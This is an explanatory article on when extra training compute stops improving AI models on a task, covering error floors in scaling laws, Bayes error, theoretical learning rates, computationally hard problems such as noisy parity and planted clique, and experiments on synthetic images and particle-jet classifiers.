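# Does training AI models with more compute stop helping on particular tasks?

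## What does it mean for a task to saturate?

A task saturates when more training compute no longer measurably improves a model's performance on it. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each one an addition or multiplication. More compute usually produces better models, but some tasks have a best possible score, and a model already close to that score has little left to gain.

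A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. Training runs examples through the network and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. For a language model, the examples are text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the loss is high when the model assigns a low probability to the token that comes next. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, and error rate, the share that are wrong, are coarser measures. If a model raises its probability for a correct answer from 60% to 90%, its loss falls, but its accuracy on that question stays the same.

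A model's size and the amount of data it is trained on determine its training compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard approximation of six FLOPs per parameter per token. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, was for the language model Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, some 850 times as much as Chinchilla.

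### The scaling law with a floor

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its compute, size or data. The version that matters most for saturation has a constant in it:

error = E + A·C^(−a)

Here C is training compute and E is the error floor, the lowest error any system could reach. The second term is the reducible error, the part that better learning could remove. A sets its size at the starting budget, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) fits this form to the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues split the reducible error into one term that falls with the number of parameters and another that falls with the number of tokens, and fitted the result to more than 400 language models. Their E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability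 that would remain even for an ideal model of the language.

Suppose that a task follows error = 2% + 8%·C^(−0.3), with C in multiples of some starting budget.

| Training compute | Error | Reducible part | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8% | – |
| 10 | 6% | 4% | 4 points |
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 1 point |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5 points |

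Each tenfold increase halves the reducible part and does not change the 2%. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, derive the general rule that a tenfold increase multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−a), so halving it takes 2^(1/a) times the resource. That is ten times the compute when the exponent a is 0.3, but about a thousand times when it is 0.1. The exponent is small in many language-model experiments, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), so large multiples of compute reduce loss only modestly.

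### Bayes error

The 2% floor in the example is arbitrary. In a real classification task, the floor exists because the inputs leave some cases ambiguous. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines the Bayes classifier as the rule that gives every input its most probable label. The Bayes error is this rule's error rate, the lowest any rule can achieve.

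Suppose a blood test gives a single number, and half of the people who take it are ill. Healthy people's readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and ill people's follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate rule puts the cut-off at 1, where the curves cross, and classifies everyone above it as ill. Because the cut-off is one standard deviation from each centre, 15.9% of each group falls on the wrong side, so the rule is wrong 15.9% of the time. Mistakes are most common near the cut-off. For example, about 73% of people with a reading of 1.5 are ill, and the rule is wrong about the other 27%. Training can help a model find the cut-off, but after that even a network with a trillion parameters can't improve on this simple rule, because the reading is the same for healthy and ill people who both score 1.5.

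A second test, independent of the first and equally informative, reduces the Bayes error to 7.9%. The average of the two readings still centres on 0 for the healthy and 2 for the ill, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.71, so the cut-off is now 1.41 standard deviations from each centre. With four such tests, the error would be 2.3%. A second copy of the first reading would not change the error. Neither would any reversible re-encoding of that reading, since Theisen and colleagues prove that invertible transformations of the inputs leave the Bayes error unchanged.

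A ceiling therefore depends on both the task and the inputs available. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) extends this point to models that generate text. It defines a reliability ceiling as the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves, and proves that no model exceeds it at any scale. It also proves that extra context raises the ceiling whenever it adds information about the answer. A patient's history or a retrieved document can raise the ceiling for a language model, as the second blood test does for the cut-off rule.

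The Bayes error is hard to know outside of invented examples, and disagreement among people is a poor estimate of it. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) discusses a set of 10,000 photographs, each labelled by about 50 people after it was reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. If we treat their disagreement as the true ambiguity, the estimated minimum error for deciding whether a picture shows an animal is higher than the 0.05% error that an existing image model had already reached, so it cannot be the true minimum. The annotators saw only the reduced pictures, but the labels used for scoring behave as if someone had assigned them before the reduction, so the annotators' uncertainty overstated the uncertainty in those labels.

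The only harmless way to beat a true floor is by luck. *ProbabilityBench* (2026), a set of classification problems with exactly known probabilities, separates expected accuracy, which cannot exceed the Bayes limit, from the accuracy measured on one finite sample, which can. On 500 patients with the single blood test, the best rule's error would typically vary by about 1.6 percentage points around 15.9%.

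### Three regions of a learning curve

The standard picture of a curve that levels off at a floor comes from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017). The team, at the Chinese technology company Baidu, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large portions of each data set, using roughly 50 years of processor time in total. Their curves are plotted against the amount of training data, not compute, and the models grow along with the data.

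Hestness and colleagues divide the curve of error against training data into three regions. In the first, the model has seen too little data to do better than guessing. On a task with 1,000 kinds of object, their image classifiers stayed near the 99.9% error of random choice until they had about 25 pictures of each kind. The second is a power-law region, where error falls along a straight line if both axes are logarithmic. All four domains they studied showed this region, but the slopes differed widely, with an exponent of 0.31 for image classification error and 0.07 for the loss of word-level language models. The third is the region of irreducible error, where the curve flattens permanently. They attribute that floor to Bayes error and other imperfections, such as wrong labels in the data.

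The evidence for the third region was thin. None of the real applications reached it, and Hestness and colleagues confirmed the floor only on toy problems. The curves for some of their smaller speech models flattened, but larger models kept improving on the same recordings. This was an early example of a plateau that could be removed, in this case by using a larger model.

### Diminishing returns and saturation

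Diminishing returns means that each further multiple of compute brings a smaller gain. In the worked example, the gains shrink from the start: 4 points, then 2, then 1, then 0.5. Without the floor, the error would run 8%, 4%, 2%, 1%, 0.5%, and the gains in points would be the same. Any power law produces shrinking gains, so they don't by themselves show that the error is near a floor.

A classifier from particle physics shows the difference between diminishing returns and saturation. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes models that sort jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, into 210 classes. Different classes can produce similar jets, so the Bayes floor is certainly above zero. Across ten compute budgets, all below 10^19 FLOPs, returns diminished but the task remained far from saturation, and the fit showed only that the loss floor is below about 0.2.

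In the strict sense, a task saturates only when the remaining gain is too small to measure, so saturation depends partly on the test. Suppose the models in the worked example each answer 1,000 fresh questions. The step from 6% to 4% error just exceeds the usual 95% margin for chance, which is about 1.9 points. The step from 4% to 3% does not exceed its margin of about 1.6 points. On this test, the task seems to saturate after a hundredfold increase in compute, at 4% error, although half of that error is still reducible. A test with 100,000 questions could also detect the steps from 3% to 2.5% and from 2.5% to 2.25%. The difference between apparent and real saturation stops mattering only at much larger compute budgets. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) observes that, in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, the floor dominates the loss so completely at large enough budgets that every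 way of dividing compute between model size and data works equally well.

People also describe benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, as saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the test's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may end. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had a high or very high saturation index. The index measures how tightly the top five models' scores cluster, and it uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. So these 29 benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, but some may still have plenty of room above the present scores.

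Estimating E by fitting the formula to the early part of a curve is risky, as the worked example shows. The first three errors, 10%, 6% and 4%, imply a floor of exactly 2%. If the third error had measured 3.6%, the same calculation would give a floor of zero; at 4.5%, it would give 3.6%. Shifts of that size are ordinary noise on a test of 1,000 questions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports the same problem with real models of 4 to 34 million parameters. Repeated fits, each on 128 training runs, agreed well near the data but gave very different floors. Such estimates become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten.

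In *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection*, Ignatov (2026) fitted the standard formula to simulated curves whose true floor was zero. The fit still produced a floor, which for some shapes of curve made up as much as 98% of the error. Across 117 published curves, the fitted floor's median share of the error was 96%, a figure that a curve with no floor can also produce. A fitted E is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling unless we know something else about the task.

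### Bounded and open-ended tasks

A bounded task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, has a fixed set of answers and a best possible score. The task ceiling is the best performance any system could reach with the information it receives. It may be 100%, as in arithmetic, or lower, as with the blood test. Majumdar classifies tasks in a similar way. In fully verifiable tasks, such as formal proofs, the input determines the correct answer. In ideally verifiable tasks, such as medical diagnosis, it would do so if someone supplied the missing facts. In unverifiable tasks, such as creative writing, correctness depends partly on taste, so no amount of context would fully determine the answer.

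The ceiling also depends on what counts as correct. Many different programs satisfy the same specification, and a model cannot predict which one a given programmer wrote, so its loss on the program's text has a floor above zero. Majumdar notes that the ceiling is 100% if the score is whether the program passes its tests. The entropy term in a language model's scaling law therefore limits how well the model can predict text, but does not set a matching limit on the tasks people use the model for.

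An open-ended task, such as research or engineering design, has no known best result. Physics presumably sets a minimum weight for a bridge that must carry a given load, but nobody can state it for every possible design, so nobody can calculate the headroom, the distance between present performance and the ceiling. The format of the answer doesn't determine whether a task is open-ended, so a sum is still a bounded task even if the model replies in an essay. A test drawn from an open-ended field can also be bounded. For example, a list of 500 programming problems has a maximum score of 500, and models can reach it while software as a whole still has room for improvement.

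These distinctions matter for AI forecasts because training compute has grown so quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. In the worked example, an increase of that size cuts the error from 10% to 2.5%, and a second one would cut it by less than half a percentage point more. Superintelligence means a system that greatly outperforms the best humans across nearly all important cognitive tasks. A forecast that growing compute will produce superintelligence has to assume that those tasks still have headroom well above the human level, and that more compute can reach it.

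## How fast can learning approach a ceiling?

Two tasks with the same error floor can require vastly different amounts of training to get near it. The speed also depends on whether progress is measured by loss or error rate, since a model can reach its error-rate floor while its loss is still well above the loss floor.

### The floor in the loss

Language models and most modern classifiers learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss. On a single example, this loss is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the right answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three.

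For a given input, let p(y) be the true probability of each possible answer y, and q(y) the model's probability. The expected loss is the average of −log q(y), weighted by how often each answer occurs. Adding and subtracting the same term splits it in two:

−Σ p(y) log q(y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the true answer. It doesn't contain q, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when q equals p for every answer and positive otherwise. This follows because ln z is never more than z − 1, so the sum of p ln(q/p) is at most the sum of q − p, which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to 1.

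Averaging over all inputs splits the loss for a whole task in the same way. Majumdar uses this split to equate the constant E in a scaling law with the entropy that remains once the input is known. The reducible part of the loss is the average divergence. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already interpreted the two terms this way, and *Scaling Learned Image Compression Models up to 1 Billion* (2025) does the same for image compression models.

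We can't compute the entropy of real text because nobody knows its true probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of public models to a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The best of those models, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, so about 7% of its loss would be reducible. The paper also includes an estimate with a floor just under Kimi's loss, which would leave almost nothing to gain. The 0.593 and 0.638 figures are for contexts of 512 bytes, and a longer context could lower the floor.

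### Why accuracy can stop improving first

A classifier only has to put its probability on the right side of 50%. In the blood-test example, 73% of people with a reading of 1.5 are ill. Suppose four models give such people different probabilities of illness:

| Model's probability of illness | Expected loss (bits) | Reducible part (bits) | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.16 | 0.32 | 73% |
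| 60% | 0.89 | 0.05 | 27% |
| 73% | 0.84 | 0 | 27% |
| 95% | 1.22 | 0.38 | 27% |

The last three models all have the lowest possible error rate, because any probability above 50% leads to the same diagnosis. But the overconfident model, at 95%, has a higher loss than the model that misdiagnoses most of these patients.

*Exponential Convergence of Testing Error for Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Pillaud-Vivien, Rudi and Bach, 2017) proves that the excess error rate can fall exponentially as training examples accumulate, even though the excess loss falls slowly. The proof covers kernel methods, which score an input by its similarity to the training examples, and measures loss as the squared error of that score. The models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model slightly after each example or small batch. The theorem requires that, for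 every input, the more likely label have a probability at least some fixed amount above 50%.

To see why, suppose the two labels are +1 and −1 and chance flips 10% of them. The ideal score for an input is its average label, which is then 0.8 or −0.8. A model whose scores are all less than 0.8 away from the ideal has the right sign everywhere, so its excess error is zero even though its loss is not. An unlucky training sample can still push some scores across zero, but the probability of that falls exponentially with the number of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Exponential Convergence Rates of Expected Classification Errors* (2018) extends the result to other losses, including logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes.

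The blood test does not meet the condition, because people with readings near 1 are ill about half the time. Moving the cut-off from 1 to 1.1 adds 0.12 percentage points to the 15.9% error, and moving it to 1.01 adds about 0.001 points. The extra error is proportional to the square of the cut-off's distance from 1. If that distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of patients, as errors in averages do, the extra error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This is far slower than exponential, although the extra error soon becomes negligible compared with the 15.9% floor.

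### Three speeds for noiseless tasks

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general theory of how fast the error can fall when the learner knows only what family of rules to choose from. Each rule assigns one of two labels to every input. The paper treats the noiseless case, in which the family contains rules with an error of zero or as close to zero as one likes. The learner sees n examples drawn independently from a fixed source, then labels new inputs from the same source.

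Older theory bounds the error for the worst possible source at each number of examples n, and the best guarantee of that kind is proportional to 1/n. This can be too pessimistic for a fixed source, because the worst source can change with n. Suppose a learner can get a certain input right only after seeing it once. If the input has probability 1/n, the learner misses it in n examples about 37% of the time, however large n is. If its probability instead stays at 1%, as it might in a fixed source, the chance of missing it falls exponentially, from 37% after 100 examples to 0.004% after 1,000. Bousquet and colleagues therefore look for a rate that holds for every fixed source, with constants that may depend on the source. They prove that only three rates are possible, except for trivially small families.

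At best, the error rate approaches its limit exponentially, shrinking like e^(−n), where n is the number of training examples. This rate is possible whenever the learner chooses from a finite list of rules. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, one of them perfect and the others each wrong on at least 10% of inputs. A wrong rule labels all n examples correctly with probability at most 0.9^n, so the chance that any wrong rule fits them all is at most 1,000 × 0.9^n. After 200 examples, this is less than one in a million. Some infinite families can be learned at the same rate, such as the rules that label a whole number "positive" if it is at least t, where t can be any whole number from 1 up. Once the learner sees that 50 is labelled positive, only 50 possible values of t remain.

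If inputs and cut-offs can be any real numbers, the error can shrink no faster than in proportion to 1/n, because there are always more possible cut-offs between the highest negative example and the lowest positive one. With n examples spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, that gap is about 2/n wide on average. A cut-off in the middle of it mislabels about 1/(2n) of new inputs, which is 0.5% after 100 examples and 0.05% after 1,000.

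The third possibility is that the error falls to zero, but arbitrarily slowly. This can happen when any rule for labeling the whole numbers is possible, because the label of 17 then gives no information about the label of 18. The learner has to see each number to know its label. For any rate chosen in advance, the examples can come from a distribution that spreads its probability over so many rare numbers that the error falls more slowly than that rate.

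A guessing game separates the three cases. An opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong if some rule in the family would still fit all the answers so far. With real cut-offs, the opponent can keep declaring guesses wrong forever by always naming a number in the range where the cut-off could still lie. With whole-number cut-offs, a learner who guesses "negative" until the first positive answer makes only finitely many mistakes. Families in which the learner can guarantee this have exponential rates. Rates are arbitrarily slow when the opponent can name ever larger groups of inputs, with every combination of labels for each group still possible. Real cut-offs do not allow this even for two numbers, since the smaller can't be positive while the larger is negative.

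*Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates apply to tasks with any bounded number of labels, such as sorting pictures into 1,000 kinds.

### How noise changes the rates

With noisy labels even the best rule makes mistakes, so the error can't fall to zero. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, study the excess error, the learner's error minus that of the best rule in the family. They find four rates instead of three:

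| Family of rules | Example | Noiseless rate | Noisy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite list | 1,000 candidate rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, but the opponent can force only finitely many mistakes | Whole-number cut-offs | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| The opponent can force endless mistakes, but not with ever larger groups | Real-number cut-offs | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| The opponent can use ever larger groups | All rules on the whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

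The notation o(n) means a quantity that grows more slowly than n. A rate of e^(−o(n)) is slower than exponential, but the learner can get arbitrarily close to an exponential rate. A rate of o(n^(−1/2)) means that the excess error eventually falls faster than 1/√n on every source, but no single faster rate holds for all of them. The blood test is an example of real-number cut-offs, and its rate of 1/n is faster than 1/√n.

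Noise increases the number of examples needed to reach a given precision. Reducing the excess error tenfold takes ten times as many examples if the error shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of examples, but would take a hundred times as many if it shrank as 1/√n.

Measured learning curves can be slower still. The image classifiers of Hestness and colleagues had an exponent of 0.31, whereas 1/√n corresponds to 0.5. The theorems allow this, because they describe the best learner for a fixed family in the long run. A long tail of rare cases may be one reason for the slowness. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) models data as a collection of separate patterns, a few common and most rare, and derives the power law in the loss from their frequencies. If the k-th most common pattern has a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.1, a model that learns the patterns in order of frequency reduces the unlearned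 share of the data by only about a fifth each time it learns ten times as many patterns. This resembles the family of all rules on the whole numbers, where each case has to be learned separately.

### Two opposite rules

The simplest noisy task shows how quickly learning can end. The learner chooses between two rules that disagree on every input. One rule is right, but random noise flips 10% of the labels, so the right rule has a measured error of 10% and the other has 90%. The learner picks the rule that agrees with more of the examples.

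The learner can choose the wrong rule only if at least half of the labels in the sample are flipped. Half is 0.4 above the expected share of 0.1, so the probability of this is at most e^(−2n × 0.4²) = e^(−0.32n) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. Hanneke and Moran's proof for finite families has the same exponent. The bound is 4% after 10 examples, 0.2% after 20 and about one in ten million after 50. The true probabilities are smaller. After 10 examples, for instance, the probability of five or more flips is 0.16%.

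The expected error is 10% plus 80 percentage points times the chance of a wrong choice. After 50 examples, when the learner has done no more arithmetic than counting to 50, the expected error is at most 10.00001%. A billion more examples or a much larger model could lower it by at most 0.00001 percentage points.

More noise raises the floor and also slows the approach to it. If random noise flips 45% of the labels, the floor is 45% and the bound becomes e^(−0.005n), so reaching the same confidence takes 3,200 examples instead of 50. The number of candidate rules matters much less. For a finite family, Hanneke and Moran bound the chance of a wrong choice by 2Ke^(−ε²n/2), where K is the number of rules and ε is the gap in error between the best rule and the next best. With a gap of 0.8, multiplying the number of rules by a million would require only about 43 more examples to keep the same bound.

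### What the rates leave out

All of these theorems measure progress against the best rule in the family, which may be far from the task ceiling. Suppose that both very low and very high readings of a blood test indicate illness. A learner restricted to a single cut-off will quickly find the best one, and its error will then level off above the Bayes error, even though a rule with two cut-offs would do much better. A larger neural network can represent more rules, so it can lower the level at which the error stops falling.

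The theorems are also stated in terms of the number of examples, not compute. Extra training compute usually goes into a larger model as well as more data, so the family changes along the curve. Majumdar's theory covers both model size and data. Under its assumptions about the structure of the data, the reducible loss depends on whichever of the two is scarcer, and increasing the other barely reduces it.

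These rates are for the best possible learner, and an ordinary one may be slower. The most direct way to learn is to choose any rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) shows that this method has five possible outcomes in the noiseless case: the three rates above, a rate of log(n)/n, and complete failure to learn. Bousquet and colleagues construct a family for which the best possible rate is exponential, but one learner that uses this method is arbitrarily slow.

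### Answers that the data determine but nobody can compute

Even a learner with enough examples and the right family of rules may be unable to find the best rule in a reasonable time. Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. For some tasks the data determine the answer, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding it.

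One such task is noisy parity. Each input is a string of random bits, and its label is 1 if a secret subset of positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation whose unknowns are which positions belong to the subset. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves m such equations in d unknowns in about m·d² steps, according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For about 1,000 examples of 1,000 bits each, this is about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

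Now suppose chance flips 10% of the labels. There are 2^1000 possible subsets, but the bound for finite families shows that 9,000 examples are enough to identify the right one with a chance of error below one in a billion. Finding it is hard, because a few wrong equations ruin the elimination. The learner could pick as many examples as there are bits, hope that none has a flipped label, and solve for the subset. With 100 bits, this works about once in 38,000 attempts, so a computer can keep trying until it succeeds. With 1,000 bits, it works about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts, and even the largest known training run used only about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs.

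Cleverer algorithms exist, but according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), the best ones are far from polynomial time even when random noise flips only about one label in √d. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret when the noise rate is fixed. Small subsets are an exception. If the learner knows that the secret has only three positions out of 1,000, a computer can test all of the roughly 166 million possibilities.

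The theoretical ceiling for noisy parity is 90% accuracy. But any parity rule with the wrong subset scores 50%, even if it is wrong about only one position, so the learner can't tell when it is close. More compute may bring no visible gain until the search finds the right subset, and then accuracy jumps from 50% to 90%.

The planted clique problem has a more gradual gap between data and computation. It starts with n points, where each pair is connected with probability 1/2. Then k of the points are chosen and all connected to each other, forming a clique. The task is to find these k points. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Detecting and Recovering Planted Θ(√n)-Cliques*, explain that the largest clique arising by chance has about 2 log₂ n points, so an exhaustive search can find any planted clique that is clearly larger. No known polynomial-time method works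 unless k is at least on the order of √n. With a million points, 2 log₂ n is about 40 and √n is 1,000.

Kunisky and Mao's own algorithms find smaller cliques at a higher price. Applied to a million points as a rough guide, since the theorems concern very large n and ignore constant factors, their results imply the following:

| Size of clique | Running time | Steps for a million points |
|---|---|---|
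| 607 | n^2 | 10^12 |
| 332 | n^2.37 | 10^14 |
| 152 | n^3.25 | 10^19.5 |
| 76 | n^4.20 | 10^25.2 |

The first row matches an algorithm from 2015. Between the last two rows, halving the clique's size multiplies the computation required by about half a million. Returns to compute diminish steeply, although the data still determine the answer.

The evidence that no fast method exists is strong but indirect. Kunisky and Mao list several broad types of algorithm proved unable to find cliques much smaller than √n, but another type could still succeed. In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted a famous hardness conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). It held that the time to solve 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about satisfying many small logical conditions at once, must grow exponentially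 with the number of variables. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables, so the practical limit hasn't changed. The result also doesn't provide a polynomial-time method for noisy parity or planted clique. A better algorithm could still raise the practical ceiling on either task without new data, but no algorithm could exceed 90% on the parity labels.

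## When does a simple classifier stop gaining from a larger model?

A larger model can remove only the errors that a smaller one makes because it is too small. Other errors come from ambiguous inputs, which no model can resolve, or from a shortage of training examples. These causes are hard to separate on ordinary data because nobody knows the lowest error rate any model could reach, so several teams have built artificial tasks for which they can calculate it.

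### Images with a known floor

Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, built such tasks from photographs. They used normalizing flows, neural networks that turn random noise into pictures through a series of reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, a flow can also calculate how likely it is to generate any given picture. They used about 15,000 photographs to train three flows, one each for cats, dogs and wild animals, and then generated new pictures from each flow.

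Bayes' rule gives the true probability of each class for these new pictures. Suppose the cat flow is nine times as likely as the dog flow to generate a picture, and the third flow almost never generates it. If the classes are equally common, the picture came from the cat flow with probability 90%, and the best possible classifier is wrong about such pictures 10% of the time. The average of this error over all the pictures is called the Bayes error, and it was 0.23%. The team did the same with ImageNet-64, a collection of small photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, and found a Bayes error of 4.03%.

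Khorasani and colleagues then trained five kinds of image classifier on 50,000 of the animal pictures. The best, ConvNeXt, misclassified 1.97% of new pictures, more than eight times the Bayes error. MobileNet, a compact network designed for phones, was only 0.4 percentage points worse. The paper states longer training closes the remaining gap, but it gives no scores for longer runs.

The known probabilities also reveal how much of a classifier's loss is reducible. For the animal pictures, where the loss floor is 0.012 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), two of the networks had these results:

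| Training pictures | ResNet-18: reducible loss (nats) | ResNet-18: reducible share of total loss | ViT-Base: reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.160 | 93% | 0.131 |
| 1,000 | 0.090 | 88% | 0.141 |
| 5,000 | 0.058 | 83% | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.033 | 73% | 0.117 |
| 40,000 | 0.026 | 68% | 0.117 |

Reducible loss fell sixfold for ResNet-18, a network with about 12 million parameters, but barely improved for ViT-Base, a vision transformer with about seven times as many. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images, so they usually need much more data before their size helps.

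Khorasani and colleagues report that the reducible loss kept falling after the total loss seemed to have levelled off. They say this happened because the floor made up most of the total. The figures for ResNet-18 don't fit that explanation, since two thirds of its loss was still reducible at 40,000 pictures. The last fourfold increase in data lowered its total loss from 0.045 to 0.038 nats, which can look flat on a chart that starts at 0.17.

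It is unclear how quickly the remaining reducible loss would disappear. At ResNet-18's average rate, halving the reducible loss takes about ten times as much data. But the paper reports an exponent of only 0.039 for ResNet-50, a larger network of the same kind, which implies about 50 million times as much data. The paper does not explain the difference. On ImageNet-64, progress stalled between 2,000 and 10,000 pictures and then resumed, so even a real plateau in the reducible loss can be temporary.

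The experiment varied the amount of data and used default training settings, so it did not directly test whether more compute or a larger version of the same network would help. The floors it found apply to generated pictures, and real photographs may have different ones.

The 0.23% floor for the animal pictures may depend on a technical setting. The team applied a "smoothing temperature" of 500 to the animal probabilities, which normally means dividing their logarithms by 500. Suppose a picture's log-probability is 1,000 higher under the cat flow than under the dog flow. Smoothing would lower the probability that the picture is a cat from nearly 100% to 88%. If the team calculated the Bayes error from smoothed probabilities, the true figure is probably below 0.23%.

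### A disputed optimum in particle physics

Particle physicists have used the same approach on jets. A standard task is to separate the jets of top quarks from the far more common background jets of lighter quarks and gluons. Physicists usually set the classifier's threshold so that it accepts half of the top jets, then score it by how many background jets it examines for each one it wrongly accepts. A higher score is better.

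In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained one transformer to generate top jets and another to generate background jets, particle by particle, as a language model generates text. Both models give an exact probability for every generated jet, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the best possible classifier. It scored about 3,300, while the best existing classifiers reached about 550. For the one classifier the team tested at several data sizes, going from 1 million to 10 million training jets of each kind brought little improvement.

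On this evidence, jet classifiers had stopped improving while still far from optimal performance. The gap also depended on how complicated the jets were. When Geuskens and colleagues kept only the first one or two particles of each jet, the classifier performed optimally. It started to fall short when they kept more than five.

Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, suspected that the transformers had exaggerated the difference between the two kinds of jet. They first generated jets with another type of model, and the optimum calculated for these jets was within a factor of two of a leading classifier's score. They then trained the transformers on these jets, whose correct optimum was already known. The optimum calculated from the transformers was far higher than the correct one, so much of the gap that Geuskens and colleagues found was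 probably an artefact.

Pang and colleagues found signs that the transformers had overfitted, meaning they had learned accidental details of their training jets. Training them on fewer jets raised the calculated optimum by orders of magnitude. A classifier can't easily learn such details, but the calculated optimum fully reflects them because it is based on the exact probabilities.

Small errors in a generator matter so much because the two classes are already easy to separate. Pang and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped clouds of points in ten dimensions, whose centres differ by 1 in every coordinate. Increasing that difference to 1.2 gives clouds that are still hard to tell from the originals, but it raises the best possible score for separating the two clouds from about 1,300 to about 13,500.

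The true limit for top jets is still unknown because the second model is also imperfect. Given one real jet and one of the model's imitations, a classifier can pick out the real one about 70% of the time, so the imitations may lack differences that exist between the real classes. *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (Koller and Reyes-González, 2026) applied the original method to jets from three other particles, the W, Z and Higgs bosons. The gap was much smaller and in some cases almost closed. The paper does not claim a definitive limit.

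The same doubt applies to the animal pictures, because Khorasani and colleagues also trained a separate generator for each class. By their measure, 36% of the generated animals closely resembled a training photograph, although the pairs they inspected showed different individuals. If each generator reproduced accidental details of its training photographs, part of the gap between 0.23% and 1.97% may come from differences that no practical classifier could learn.

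### Whether size, data or inputs limit a classifier

Another way to find out what limits a classifier is to vary its size, data and inputs separately. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, did this for a task with ten classes of simulated jet. They trained transformers of many sizes on different numbers of jets and fitted this formula:

loss = 0.32 + 11.27/N^0.44 + 7.22/D^0.22

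Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training jets, each used once. With 100 million jets, the size of the full training set, the formula gives the following losses:

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Loss due to limited data | Total loss, with the floor of 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.071 | 0.126 | 0.517 |
| 1 million | 0.026 | 0.126 | 0.471 |
| 10 million | 0.009 | 0.126 | 0.455 |
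| 100 million | 0.003 | 0.126 | 0.449 |

A classifier with 1 million parameters is close to the point where a larger model stops helping, but it would still gain much from more data. Any increase in size could lower its loss by at most 0.026, while training on ten times as many jets would lower it by about 0.050.

Better inputs made the largest difference. When the inputs were only the momentum and direction of each jet's 40 most energetic particles, the fitted floor was 0.74. Adding each particle's type and details of its track lowered the floor to 0.33. Using up to 128 particles instead of 40 then made almost no difference. These floors are extrapolations, with the weaknesses described earlier, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.33 is far larger than the stated uncertainties.

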